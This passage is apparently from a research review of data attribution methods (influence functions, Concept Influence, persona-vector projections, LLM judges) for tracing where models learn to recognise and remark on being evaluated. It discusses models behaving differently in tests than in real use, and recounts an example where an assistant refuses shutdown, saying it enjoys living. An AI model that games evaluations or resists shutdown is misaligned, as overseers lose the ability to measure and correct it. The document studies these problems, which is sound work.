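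Attribution to one sentence could easily miss the examples that taught the model to express the same suspicion in different words. Only 13.3% of the sentences that the judge flagged on Fortress began with "The user might be testing", and 0.2% began with "This is clearly a test". The probabilities of those two sentences had a correlation of 0.59, but the correlation between the first and "This is a fictional scenario", which Kimi also writes, was just 0.08.

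Attribution could also find examples that have nothing to do with suspicion. The log-probability of a sentence is a sum over its tokens, so an example that doubles the chance of a sentence opening with "The user" raises the target exactly as much as one that doubles the chance of "testing" after "The user might be". An SFT set full of written reasoning probably contains far more examples of the first kind. It may also contain programming help with a phrase like "the user might be testing a login page", and an accurate influence function would correctly give that example a high score.

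*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) reports this sort of overlap in small models, where the most influential samples shared many tokens with the target text. Earlier work with influence functions found that influence depends more on abstract similarities in larger models, so the problem may shrink with scale. Scoring only the probability of "testing", given the words before it, would also help.

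### Aware answers minus unaware answers

A contrast removes more of the irrelevant material. The developer takes two answers to the same prompt, one with VEA and one without, and sets

f(θ) = log P(aware answer | x, θ) − log P(unaware answer | x, θ)

Whatever the two answers share, such as the topic or the habit of opening with "The user", now largely cancels.

The best evidence that this matters comes from research on toxicity. Coalson and colleagues first tried the standard approach, averaging the gradients of many toxic completions and using EK-FAC to score each document against the average. They trained Pythia-160M, a small language model, on a billion tokens of web text, removed the top-scored documents and retrained from scratch. Removing up to 10% of the data lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half lowered it by 33% but raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts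 text, by 21%.

They found that the high-scoring documents were often full of punctuation and common words like "the". A toxic sentence is mostly ordinary English, so training on ordinary English makes toxic sentences more probable. The influence functions may have been quite accurate, but their target was too broad.

They changed the scores by subtracting the average gradient of non-toxic completions and scoring each token separately. Scoring tokens separately is possible because a document's loss is the sum of its tokens' losses. Selecting the top tokens still worked poorly, so they favored documents with many high-scoring tokens, added the neighboring token on each side of each selected token, and capped the selection at 2% of all tokens. Then they trained the model to make the selected tokens less likely.

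The share of prompts that drew at least one toxic completion in 25 tries fell from 56.0% to 5.4% in Pythia-160M. Removing documents that a toxicity classifier flagged lowered it only to 30.4%. However, Coalson and colleagues' method had both better scores and a stronger intervention, because penalizing a token does more than deleting it. They chose the penalty because they considered removal insufficient. Their result therefore supports contrastive, token-level scoring, but it gives little evidence of what deletion alone would achieve.

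Both changes would suit evaluation awareness, where a long reasoning response may contain only one remark about testing. The two answers in a contrast should differ in little besides evaluation awareness. Aranguri and Bloom found that models refuse harmful requests more often in answers with VEA, so carelessly chosen pairs would produce a target that is partly refusal. Pairing answers that both comply or both refuse would reduce this problem.

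Even a clean contrast may combine different kinds of awareness. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separates remarks in a model's reasoning that the user is testing its abilities from remarks that the user is testing its boundaries. On Fortress, Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often after the first kind than after the second. When the researchers inserted such remarks into reasoning that had none, 10 of 11 insertions shifted compliance in the expected direction. If a developer combines both kinds in one target, the top-ranked examples may include some that make the model more compliant in tests and some that make it less compliant.

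### Concept Influence

Another option is to score an activation instead of the answer's wording. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why this might help. A model fine-tuned on extreme opinions gave a violent answer to a question about revenge, and the answer also mentioned identity verification, privacy and free speech law. With that answer as the target, ordinary influence functions pointed to training data about legal terms, tax relief and cooking. When the target was a direction for "evil" in the model's activations, the top topics included conspiracy theories, criminality and historical oppression. This is one answer from one model, but the legal material plausibly contributed to the answer's wording and not to its violence.

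Let a(x, θ) be the model's activations at some layer on prompt x, and let v be a direction in that layer, for instance a linear probe for evaluation awareness. The target is the activation's component along v:

f(θ) = vᵀ a(x, θ)

Write J(x) for the matrix of derivatives of the activations with respect to the parameters. By the chain rule, the gradient of f is J(x)ᵀ v. For a training example z, let g(z) be the gradient of its loss with respect to its own activations at that layer. Its parameter gradient is then J(z)ᵀ g(z), at least for the layers that feed into those activations. Substituting both into the influence formula gives

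score(z) = −(1/n) vᵀ J(x) H⁻¹ J(z)ᵀ g(z)

This method, called Concept Influence, changes only the target, so it still requires H⁻¹, which Kowal and colleagues approximate with EK-FAC.

Because EK-FAC treats layers separately, an example's score doesn't include its effect on the layers above v. This is an advantage for a developer who wants to know where recognition came from, because those layers may contain some of the computation that turns recognition into a remark. It would be a serious omission if the developer cared about the remarks.

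The choice of prompts also matters, because an example that makes the model treat every prompt as a test would raise f on test prompts without helping the model tell tests from deployment. A better target is the average of vᵀa over test prompts minus its average over deployment prompts. The extra gradients for the deployment prompts take little computation compared with scoring a large training set.

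The direction's sign also needs checking. Heidari and colleagues defined their direction so that higher scores mean deployment, but at several layers, especially in the OLMo models, its AUROC fell below chance. At such a layer, the direction points the wrong way for the prompts in question, so the ranking would put examples at the top that belong at the bottom.

### From Concept Influence to a simple projection

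Kowal and colleagues show that three approximations turn Concept Influence into a much cheaper method, and that dropping one more term makes it cheaper still:

1. Replace H with the identity matrix, as gradient similarity does. Apart from a constant, the score becomes −vᵀ M g(z), where M = J(x) J(z)ᵀ.
2. Replace M with the identity matrix too, which leaves −vᵀ g(z).
3. Replace −g(z), the direction in which activations would have to move to lower the example's loss, with the difference between two sets of activations. If the example has prompt u and response r, and the model by itself would write r′, the score becomes vᵀ[a(u, r) − a(u, r′)].
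4. Drop the model's own response, leaving vᵀ a(u, r).

The second step loses the most information. M describes how a parameter update that shifts the activations on the training example would shift them on the test prompt. Setting M to the identity assumes that every shift carries over unchanged, which removes the test prompt from the formula. An SFT example about travel planning then gets the same score whether the developer is worried about exams or about simulated companies with tempting secrets. The third step is more of an analogy than a derivation. Training moves the model from what it would have written toward the response in the data, so the difference between the two should roughly show which way its activations will move.

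The formula in step 3 is the projection difference that Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in *Persona Vectors* (2025). A persona vector is a direction for a character trait, such as sycophancy, and their method extracts it automatically from a plain-language description of the trait. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that developers can use the projection difference to screen fine-tuning data, and that it can catch problems that content filters based on language models miss. Computing the difference requires only the model from before fine-tuning, so developers can screen the data before training on it.

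Kowal and colleagues call the formula in step 4 the vector filter. They timed all the methods on 1,000 training examples:

| Method | Time for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| Influence functions | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds |
| Projection difference | 142 seconds |
| Vector filter | 57 seconds |

The first two times don't include computing the inverse Hessian, so the real difference is larger. At these speeds, OLMo 3's 2.1 million SFT examples would take about 28 days with influence functions, three and a half days with projection difference, and 33 hours with the vector filter. Long reasoning would increase all three times, and projection difference might slow down the most because the model has to write its own response to every training prompt.

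For evaluation awareness, the model's own response may be worth the time it takes to generate. Suppose the training data include a multiple-choice exam question with a plain correct answer. Its activations might have a component of 5.0 along v with the training response and 4.9 with the model's own, since the question looks like a test either way. A chat message whose training response includes speculation about being tested might have components of 2.0 and 0.5. The vector filter would rank the exam question first, by 5.0 to 2.0. Projection difference would rank the chat message first, by 1.5 to 0.1, which is surely the better ranking.

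In later retraining tests on emergent misalignment, Concept Influence did at least as well as ordinary influence functions, and the versions that need less compute were often competitive. The choice of target has a large effect on the scores. Influence functions and Concept Influence use the same curvature approximation and differ only in the target, yet their scores correlated at just 0.37 to 0.45 on three of the four datasets. Concept Influence scores generally agreed more with those from methods that use the same vector.

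### Scoring by activation differences and by reading

A related method starts from a change between two checkpoints, rather than from a named trait as projection difference does. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Xiao and Aranguri studied a behavior that OLMo 2 learned during preference training. For prompts that the earlier and later checkpoints answered differently, they ran both answers through the earlier checkpoint and subtracted one answer's average activations from the other's. They averaged these differences over 150 prompts to get a single direction.

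For each preference pair, the method subtracts the rejected response's activations from the preferred response's. The pair's score is the cosine similarity between this difference and the direction. Scoring all 378,000 pairs took about 12 hours on one H100 GPU and cost $30. A gradient-based method took 128 hours and cost $320.

SFT examples have no rejected response, so Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, compared how two models process the same text. For each training document, they subtracted the average activations of the model before SFT from those of the model after it. They did the same for prompts that elicit the behavior, and scored documents by the cosine similarity between the two shifts. However, SFT may shift the activations on all text similarly, for instance because the model has become more like an assistant. Subtracting the average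 shift over all documents first would leave more of the shift that is specific to the behavior.

LLM judges score training documents without using the trained model's internals. Rosser and Lee had Gemini 3 Flash read each document and score it from −5 to 5 for its potential influence on a behavior. They instructed it to ignore the topic and look for indirect signals, such as deferring to the user, avoiding disagreement or accepting assumptions without question. They also instructed it to give most ordinary coding answers a zero. For evaluation awareness, the prompt would need to list different signals, perhaps guessing at the user's motives or reasoning about how someone will grade the answer.

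A judge can give reasons and detect a pattern that no single sentence expresses. But it has no information about the model being trained, so it gives a document the same score whether that model already has the trait or has never shown it. Rosser and Lee chose their prompt and judge by checking agreement with Claude Opus 4.6 on 100 documents, which doesn't test whether either judge can predict the effects of training. Having a judge read every document isn't especially cheap either. Scoring Goodfire's preference pairs with GPT-5-mini cost $500.

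*LoRIF* (2026) gives a reason to be cautious about both judges and raw activations. It checks how relevant the retrieved examples look and whether one more training step on them makes the target text more probable. On OLMo-3-7B, examples with similar activations looked relevant but did less to raise the probability than examples selected using gradients. A single training step is a much weaker test than retraining, but it measures an effect on the model.

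### What a direction for evaluation awareness responds to

All vector-based methods depend on v. Most studies derive it by comparing benchmark questions with chat messages, which differ in far more than whether anyone is testing the model. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, an ICLR workshop paper, Devbunova (2026) separated format from purpose by having a language model rewrite ordinary chat requests as benchmark questions and by using opening lines from a dialogue benchmark as casual evaluation prompts. The table gives the share of prompts that probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified as evaluations.

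| Prompts | Usual probe | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Casual prompts from a dialogue benchmark | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary chat requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Chat requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe evidently detected the format. Prompt length can't explain the result, because Devbunova matched lengths between the main groups. Tone doesn't seem to explain it either, since rewriting chat requests in a formal academic tone had almost no effect.

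The second probe looks much better, but its success is harder to interpret. It was trained on prompts from the same four sources, so it may have learned what dialogue-benchmark lines and machine-rewritten questions look like. Devbunova acknowledges that some of the groups are only proxies. Neither probe classified any prompt from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench as an evaluation. Nguyen and colleagues used another model and other training prompts, and their probes did flag safety benchmarks, so the result depends on how one builds the probe.

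If the target is the usual probe, even perfect attribution would find examples that strengthen the model's response to exam formats. Deleting those examples might damage its exam performance without affecting its recognition of safety tests. Building v from pairs of prompts that differ only in a statement about who is asking, like the 16 pairs Heidari and colleagues used to build their direction, avoids this format problem. But v may then capture how a model processes being told about an evaluator rather than how it infers one.

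The relevant cues may also change with model size. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) asked six models with up to about 14 billion parameters to classify prompts as evaluation or deployment and explain why. In models under 5 billion parameters, formatting and artificial-looking details made up over 90% of the reasons. At around 12 billion, that share fell to about 60%, while recognizing a known benchmark and reasoning about the prompt's purpose rose to about 35%.

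A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, but a second measurement supports the same conclusion. Singh and Chaudhary traced the classification to individual words in the prompt. The top 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the signal in Phi-3 Mini and about 45% in the larger Phi-3 Medium.

Scoring examples with a smaller model is a popular way to save compute, but it may be unreliable for situational awareness. Coalson and colleagues scored toxic data for large models with a much smaller one. Together with batched gradients and lower numerical precision, this cut the time for a billion tokens from 145 hours to 7.5. Toxic words are probably much the same for models of any size. But if a small model recognizes tests by their format and a large one by their content, the small model's scores could point to the wrong examples.

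### When the remark follows the answer

A developer who cares about evaluation gaming wants to remove the examples that make a model act differently in tests. VEA is a useful target for this only if the remarks, or whatever produces them, also change the model's behavior. Knecht and colleagues (2026) tested how the remarks themselves affect the behavior of eight open-weight reasoning models, using 500 questions each on safety, alignment, moral dilemmas and political opinion.

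Knecht and colleagues inserted a sentence about being evaluated about a third of the way through the model's reasoning, let the model continue, and compared its answers with those it gave after an unrelated self-reflective sentence. The difference was close to zero on all four benchmarks. Cutting the reasoning just before the model's first unprompted remark about being evaluated, then resampling until no such remark appeared, also changed little. Inserting the same sentence at the start of the reasoning had more effect, moving political answers 11.3 percentage points toward taking no side. They suggest that a model settles on its answer early and makes the remark afterward.

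Averages over eight models can hide exceptions. Qwen3-32B accounted for most of the effect on safety questions, and *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found its large effects in the same model. Aranguri and Bloom also found that remarks about evaluation make Kimi K2.5 refuse more often on Fortress. The effects of the two kinds of remark might also partly cancel in an average. So the remarks seem to matter for some models on some prompts, but a developer can't assume they will matter for a new model.

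A null result for the remarks also wouldn't rule out an effect on the underlying recognition. A model might recognize a test from the prompt, choose its answer accordingly and only then mention the test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) finds that detecting tests, behaving differently in them and responding to steering are only weakly linked, although its in-depth behavioral analysis covers only one model.

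For evaluation gaming, a more direct target is the gap in behavior. The developer writes two versions of a prompt, one that looks like a test and one that looks like real use, and sets

f(θ) = log P(safe answer | test version) − log P(safe answer | real-use version)

For a type-hint organism, code with type hints would replace the safe answer. This target has an ordinary gradient and requires neither a remark nor a probe. It does require two versions of a scenario that call for the same answer. These are difficult to write for safety tests, because the details that make a scenario look artificial often also change the right answer.

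### Correct scores for the wrong target

Suppose an SFT set contains three groups of examples, and a perfect attribution method predicts the effect of deleting each group. The table gives invented effects on three possible targets.

| Deleted group | VEA rate | Activation along the usual probe | Gap between test and real-use behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses that mention tests | −6 points | −0.1 | 0 |
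| Multiple-choice exam questions | 0 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Responses that reason about users' motives | −1 point | −0.1 | −5 points |

Each target ranks a different group first, even though every number is correct. A developer who attributes VEA would delete the responses that mention tests, and one who relies on the probe would delete the exam questions. In both cases the model would still behave differently in tests. A developer with a favorite explanation could also choose the target that supports it. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) similarly warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever attribution method gives the desired result.

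A removal test that measures the same target wouldn't expose the mistake. In this example, deleting the responses that mention tests lowers VEA by six points, while deleting as many random examples might barely change it, so the attribution would look successful. To catch the error, the developer has to evaluate the retrained model on a measure that wasn't used in the scoring, such as the behavior gap if the attribution targeted VEA.

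## How accurate attribution is on large language models

Researchers can test attribution scores in three ways. Retrieval tests check whether documents planted in the fine-tuning set rank near the top. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) measures how well the scores predict the outputs of models trained on random subsets of the data. Removal tests check whether retraining without the top-scored examples changes the model's behavior more than retraining without randomly chosen ones. A developer who wants to remove evaluation awareness needs scores that pass the removal test, but most of the evidence on large language models comes from retrieval tests, which take the least compute.

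A method can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. If a model already learned a fact in pretraining, a fine-tuning document that repeats the fact is a correct retrieval, but deleting it changes nothing. An example may also help to teach a behavior without showing it, and finding that example would count as a mistake in a retrieval test but a success in a removal test. A high LDS doesn't guarantee success in a removal test either, because LDS uses random subsets, which keep part of every group of redundant examples.

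LDS is also the hardest of the three to measure on a large model, because it requires so much retraining. Researchers have computed it for smaller language models, but *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attribution methods for language models, describes scaling it further as infeasible. MAGIC's near-perfect LDS came from Gemma-2B, which has about 2 billion parameters. For larger models, the evidence comes mainly from retrieval and a few removal tests.

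### Scores for models that nobody retrained

In 2023, *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* reported EK-FAC scores for four models with between 810 million and 52 billion parameters. Earlier work had only covered models of up to about 300 million. In the 2023 paper's best-known query, a user tells an AI assistant that an experiment is over and asks it to consent to being shut down. The assistant refuses and says it enjoys living and learning.

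For the 810-million-parameter model, the top 20 training passages shared short phrases with this exchange and little else. One was about Anglican bishops in colonial America, and another about an Israeli coalition government that had lost its right to "continue existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage came from a science fiction story in which a computer named Hal counts down to an engine burn and is sorry that the crew can't stay. Another followed a man dying of thirst in a desert. Both passages share the exchange's theme of survival and farewell but few of its words.

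The researchers concluded that such role-playing comes from imitating similar characters in the training data, not from sophisticated planning. That is plausible, but the passages support it only if the scores are accurate. Nobody retrained the 52-billion-parameter model without the story about Hal, which the paper says would be prohibitively expensive. The researchers checked accuracy only on models with up to 810 million parameters, by comparing the scores with the proximal Bregman response function. Bae and colleagues had found that this function can differ a lot from the result of retraining.

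The scores are also for pretrained models, while the assistant that refused to be shut down was larger and fine-tuned. At best, they explain why the model could already give such an answer before fine-tuning, but developers who suspect their SFT data need to know why fine-tuning made that answer likely.

In the paper, a few passages had much higher scores than the rest, but the total influence on a typical response was spread over many passages. This suggests that deleting a handful of examples may have little effect.

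*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes et al., 2024) applied EK-FAC to two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and scored 5 million pretraining documents for 40 factual and 40 math questions. The answer appeared in a question's 500 top-ranked documents for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. These figures aren't quite accuracy rates, since the documents were only a sample of the pretraining data and may not have contained every answer.

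For the math questions, the answer almost never appeared in the top 500 documents, even when it was elsewhere in the sample. The top documents often showed how to do the calculation, sometimes in code. A document that scored highly for one question about the slope of a line tended to score highly for other slope questions, but each document had less influence than for the factual questions. Recognizing a test is probably closer to applying a procedure than to recalling a fact. If so, many documents would each contribute a little, and errors in the scores could easily hide those contributions.

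Ruis and colleagues ran a removal test on a 7-billion-parameter model that they fine-tuned for reasoning and reading comprehension. Deleting examples according to their EK-FAC scores lowered accuracy significantly more than deleting the same number at random, and more than deleting those chosen by gradient similarity. This is good evidence for EK-FAC at this scale, but they measured task accuracy, which may behave differently from a trait like evaluation awareness.

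### Finding examples known to carry a property

Attribution should be easier for fine-tuning, because the dataset is small and researchers can plant the relevant examples themselves. But in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly even there. They used LoRA to fine-tune Llama2-7b on 20 harmful examples mixed with benign ones, which raised its rate of harmful answers from 0.24% to about 90%. They then checked whether the top-ranked example for a harmful answer was itself harmful.

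When half of the examples were harmful, three gradient-based methods were right at least 92% of the time. When the examples included 230 benign ones, DataInf, a low-compute approximation of influence functions, was right 7.3% of the time, and the other two were right less than 1%. Picking an example at random would have been right 8% of the time. For an answer about insider trading, DataInf ranked a list of ways to recycle paper first. RepSim, which compares the model's final-layer activations at the last token of each text, was right 97.7% of the time.

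Li and colleagues offer three explanations:

- The methods add damping to the curvature matrix before inverting it. In a LoRA-tuned model, the result can be close to a multiple of the identity matrix, so the curvature correction does almost nothing.
- It is unclear when fine-tuning has converged, and the gradients are unstable from one checkpoint to the next.
- Influence functions measure changes in parameters, which may not reflect changes in behavior. Harmful and benign fine-tuning moved Llama2's parameters equally far, but only harmful fine-tuning made the model unsafe.

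They consider the argument about parameters and behavior the most fundamental, but it seems to me the weakest.

An influence score depends on how far the parameters move along the gradient of the target function, not on how far they move overall, so two changes of equal length can have very different scores. The point about damping is more serious, but it holds only where the damping is much larger than the curvature. Ruis and colleagues' removal test suggests the curvature correction can help considerably.

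The default settings may partly explain the poor results. Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, point out that Li and colleagues averaged scores over all layers, so a few layers with large scores can dominate the average. Vitel and Chhabra added noise to language-understanding datasets, removed the 30% of examples that scored worst and retrained, using models of up to 7 billion parameters and ten random seeds. Middle attention layers gave better scores than the first layers, and combining layers by rank or by vote often worked better than averaging.

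In a harder version of DATE-LM's search for harmful examples, Jiao and colleagues hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, then added 66 to 121 safe refusals of similar requests. They measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. On Llama3.1-8B, adding the refusals lowered the average score from 0.989 to 0.585 for RepSim and from 0.627 to 0.372 for LESS, which compares gradients after rescaling them as the training optimizer does. The score for Wildguard, a safety classifier that reads the examples, fell only from 0.827 to 0.817.

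OLMo 3's data would pose the same difficulty. The SFT responses with and without VEA answer the same kinds of request in much the same style, so a gradient-based method could easily mix them up.

The choice of target was an even bigger problem. On Pythia-1B, every gradient-based method found the JailbreakBench examples almost perfectly when the target was reference answers from the unsafe datasets, but did no better than chance when the target was the model's own unsafe answers. A developer who attributes VEA would normally use the model's own answers. Subtracting the gradients of unaware answers might help, but the experiment didn't include this.

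### Keyword search and the dilution effect

BM25, a standard form of keyword search, ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. It uses no information about the model, yet it often beats attribution methods at retrieval. Sindlinger and colleagues report that TrackStar's developers found their attribution method worse than BM25 at retrieving passages that state a given fact.

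The accuracy of keyword search depends on how the documents are worded. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) trained nine models on invented encyclopedia articles and near-copies that lacked the crucial facts, and disguised many of the questions. The best of eleven text-search methods put a correct source in its top ten only 37.3% of the time on average.

Gradient-based methods often miss even documents that plainly state the fact in question. To learn why, Yu, Wang and colleagues built a benchmark called CATT in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026). They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, such as a function that always returns the same value, so the model could have learned these facts only from the planted documents. They varied the number of documents per fact and added distractors, which have the same format as the test question but concern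 something else. If N documents state a fact, recall is the share of them that a method ranks in its top N.

With one document per fact, recall was about 0.9 for TRAK and 0.70 for EK-FAC. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, recall fell below 0.1 for TRAK and to 0.45 for EK-FAC. Distractors reduced TRAK's recall to almost zero. The other gradient-based methods stayed below 0.35 throughout. On a second task, in which the model learned rules for sorting objects, no gradient-based method exceeded 0.32. BM25 did well on both tasks because the function names and attributes were distinctive. RepSim did badly, although it had done very well in Li and colleagues' experiments. It may be good at telling harmful examples from benign ones but poor at telling one fact from another.

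Yu and colleagues trace the failures to dilution. A document's score averages over all its tokens, though only a few of them carry the fact. The training loss makes this worse. If the model gives a token the probability p, then

gradient of −log p = (1 − p) × gradient of −log[p/(1 − p)]

The left side is the gradient of the usual loss, and the right side contains the gradient of a loss based on log-odds. A token that the model predicts with 99% probability has a hundredth of the weight it would have under the log-odds loss, and one predicted with 50% probability has half. Tokens that state a well-learned fact tend to have high probability, so they contribute almost nothing to the average.

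Yu and colleagues tried two fixes. One uses log-odds gradients, and the other averages only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. The table shows their effect, for 50 documents per fact with distractors, on the simplest method, which multiplies the two gradients without curvature correction.

| Scoring | Recall |
|---|---|
| Usual loss, all tokens | 0.01 |
| Usual loss, top ten tokens | 0.30 |
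| Log-odds, all tokens | 0.35 |
| Log-odds, top ten tokens | 1.00 |

Across all settings, the two fixes together raised average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. But CATT's answers are single tokens, unlike remarks about testing. The best number of tokens to keep also varied between tasks, and a developer who doesn't know the responsible examples has no obvious way to choose that number.

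Log-odds scores also have a theoretical drawback. The model didn't train on the log-odds loss, so the scores no longer approximate the effect of deleting one example. Yet they did better in a removal test on an existing benchmark of factual knowledge, averaged over eight retraining seeds. At the largest number of deletions, the drop in accuracy grew from 8% to 40% for TRAK and, with both fixes, from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC. Redundancy could explain this, since someone deleting a whole group of documents needs them all ranked near the top, even if each has little effect on its own.

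### Properties that occur naturally in the data

Planted documents state their facts outright, but Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions on properties found in ordinary text. They trained GPT-2-type models, with at most a few hundred million parameters, on up to 5.6 billion tokens. For each property, they trained one model on all the text and another with the sentences that showed the property removed. They kept only the test questions that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, then checked whether influence functions ranked the removed sentences highly for those questions.

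The influence methods' results varied widely by property. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences showed the same grammatical pattern. The share was at most 51% for word order in questions and for words like "anymore", which need a negation, at most 35% for facts, and at most 30% for reflexive pronouns like "himself". K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns and TrackStar on facts, while gradient similarity was consistently the weakest. BM25 found the reflexive pronouns perfectly but did worse than the best influence method on most of the other properties.

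Many of the apparent mistakes may be correct attributions. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive pronoun, but it could well help a model learn to prefer "the boy hurt himself" to "the boy hurt herself". For facts about pairs such as Paris and France, 66% of the top-ranked sentences in the Wikipedia model mentioned only one of the two. In a concurrent study that Sindlinger and colleagues describe, deleting influential sentences that lacked the grammatical pattern lowered accuracy more than deleting random sentences did.

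Removing every sentence that mentioned both halves of a fact, and some that mentioned only one, lowered the Wikipedia model's accuracy on facts only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The filter may have missed some sentences, and some of the remaining accuracy may come from good guessing. But deleting the obvious examples left most of the measured knowledge in place, and a developer who deletes every response that mentions a test could get the same result. The study used only one random seed, and its models are tiny by current standards.

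### When retrieval and removal disagree

DATE-LM gives the clearest comparison of the two standards, because Jiao and colleagues retrained models after deleting the examples each method ranked highest. In one task, the models learned ordinary facts, each supported by ten examples. In the other, half of the examples about an entity gave a consistently false answer, such as Canada instead of Italy. For each task, the table shows the share of supporting examples that each method ranked in its top 50. It also shows the share of test questions that Llama3.1-8B still answered as before when it was retrained without the method's top ten examples. A lower share after retraining means that removing those examples had a stronger effect.

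| Method | Ordinary facts, found | Ordinary facts, left after removal | False facts, found | False facts, left after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 86.6% | 39.3% | 31.3% | 27.3% |
| RepSim | 37.0% | 40.0% | 62.5% | 20.2% |
| LESS | 3.6% | 29.3% | 49.1% | 23.0% |
| Gradient similarity | 25.7% | not reported | 62.6% | 1.0% |

On ordinary facts, BM25 retrieved almost all the supporting examples and LESS retrieved almost none, yet deleting the examples LESS selected removed more of the knowledge. On false facts, RepSim and gradient similarity were equally good at retrieval, but deleting the examples selected by one left 20.2% of the false answers in place, compared with 1.0% for the other.

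These effect sizes are hard to interpret because Jiao and colleagues don't report a random-removal baseline for this test. They chose questions that the original model had answered the same way in all five runs, so some answers would probably have changed after any retraining. The drop to 1.0% is also suspiciously large. Based on the dataset's totals, each entity had around 60 false examples on average, so deleting ten should still leave about 50 to learn from.

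The removal test on unsafe examples shows how large the noise can be. Llama3.1-8B gave the most harmful kind of answer to 40.7% of ToxicChat prompts after training on all the data, 32.0% when all 97 unsafe examples were removed, and 22.7% when Jiao and colleagues removed only the 30 examples that LESS ranked highest. Removing some of the unsafe examples can hardly work better than removing all of them, so much of the difference is probably chance. On JailbreakBench, removing RepSim's top 30 appeared to make the model less safe, with the rate rising from 60.0% to 74.0%, although RepSim had identified the unsafe examples almost perfectly.

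Attribution also did poorly at choosing useful data. Jiao and colleagues selected 10,000 of 200,000 instruction examples to improve Llama3.1-8B on a particular benchmark. Gradient similarity took about 11 times as much compute as random selection and did slightly worse on all three benchmarks, while a version of RepSim that averages over all tokens matched or beat random selection on each.

### How far the methods agree

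A developer might trust a ranking more if several methods ranked the same examples highly. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* compared 12 methods on seven LoRA-tuned models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The four families of methods use gradients, the model's activations, separate text-embedding models and shared words. Gradient-based rankings had almost no correlation with embedding-based rankings.

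The study also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two examples another method would rank higher, where guessing is right half the time. Within a family of methods, accuracy was often above 75%. Across families, it exceeded 65% only between methods based on shared words and those based on embeddings. On the instruction data for OLMo 2, gradients rescaled for the optimizer predicted which example influence functions would rank higher only 56% of the time, even though both methods are gradient-based.

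Because the methods disagree, the choice of method can largely determine which examples a developer deletes. The disagreement doesn't show which method is right, and the study included no removal tests. The researchers also read some of the examples that each method rated as similar. Methods based on gradients, activations and embeddings often grouped safety refusals with statements of the model's knowledge cutoff date, though the topics are unrelated. A developer looking for the source of situational awareness could therefore end up with a list of refusals.

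### The largest models that researchers have checked

The table compares the studies by the largest model in each and the standard they used. "B" stands for billion parameters.

| Study | Largest model | Methods | Ground truth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* | 52B scored, 0.8B checked | EK-FAC | Proximal Bregman response function, no retraining | EK-FAC matched it better than gradient products did |
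| Ruis and colleagues | 35B scored, 7B checked | EK-FAC | Documents containing the answer; removal test at 7B | Answer in top 500 for 30% of factual questions at 35B; removal beat random at 7B |
| Jiao and colleagues | 8B | Gradient similarity, LESS, RepSim, BM25 and others | Planted examples; retraining after removal | Retrieval and removal often disagreed |
| Li and colleagues | 7B | DataInf, two other gradient-based methods, RepSim | Planted harmful examples | Gradient-based methods at or below chance on Llama2 when harmful data were rare |
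| Vitel and Chhabra | 7B | Several gradient-based methods | Retraining after removing 30% of noisy data | Choice of layers and how to combine them changed the results |
| Yu and colleagues | 4B for retrieval | TRAK, EK-FAC, BM25 and others | Invented facts; a separate removal test | Redundancy lowered recall; two fixes raised it by 35–72 points |
| Sindlinger and colleagues | Under 1B | K-FAC, TrackStar, gradient similarity, BM25 | Models trained with and without a property | At most 30–86% of the top ten showed the grammatical pattern, and at most 35% the fact |
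| *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* | 8B | 12 methods from four families | None, agreement only | Little agreement between families |

In these studies, the largest model used to check predictions by retraining is Llama3.1-8B, but the largest with published attribution scores has 52 billion parameters, more than six times as many. The gap is wider for some methods than for others. Jiao and colleagues left EK-FAC out of their 8-billion-parameter experiments because it needed too much memory and compute, so their retraining results don't test the method that produced the scores at 52 billion.

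The datasets differ in size even more than the models do. DATE-LM's removal tests used about 5,000 to 10,000 fine-tuning examples, while OLMo 3's SFT set has 2.1 million. A developer could compute scores for the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on that set, but none of these experiments shows how well the scores would predict the effect of deleting examples and retraining at that scale.

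## Attribution tests where the responsible examples are known

When a removal test fails, either the scores were wrong or the trait came from too many examples. Researchers can rule out the second explanation by mixing trait-inducing examples with harmless ones themselves. They then score the mixture, delete the top-scored examples and retrain. This is a positive control, a test that any working method should pass.

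### Emergent misalignment

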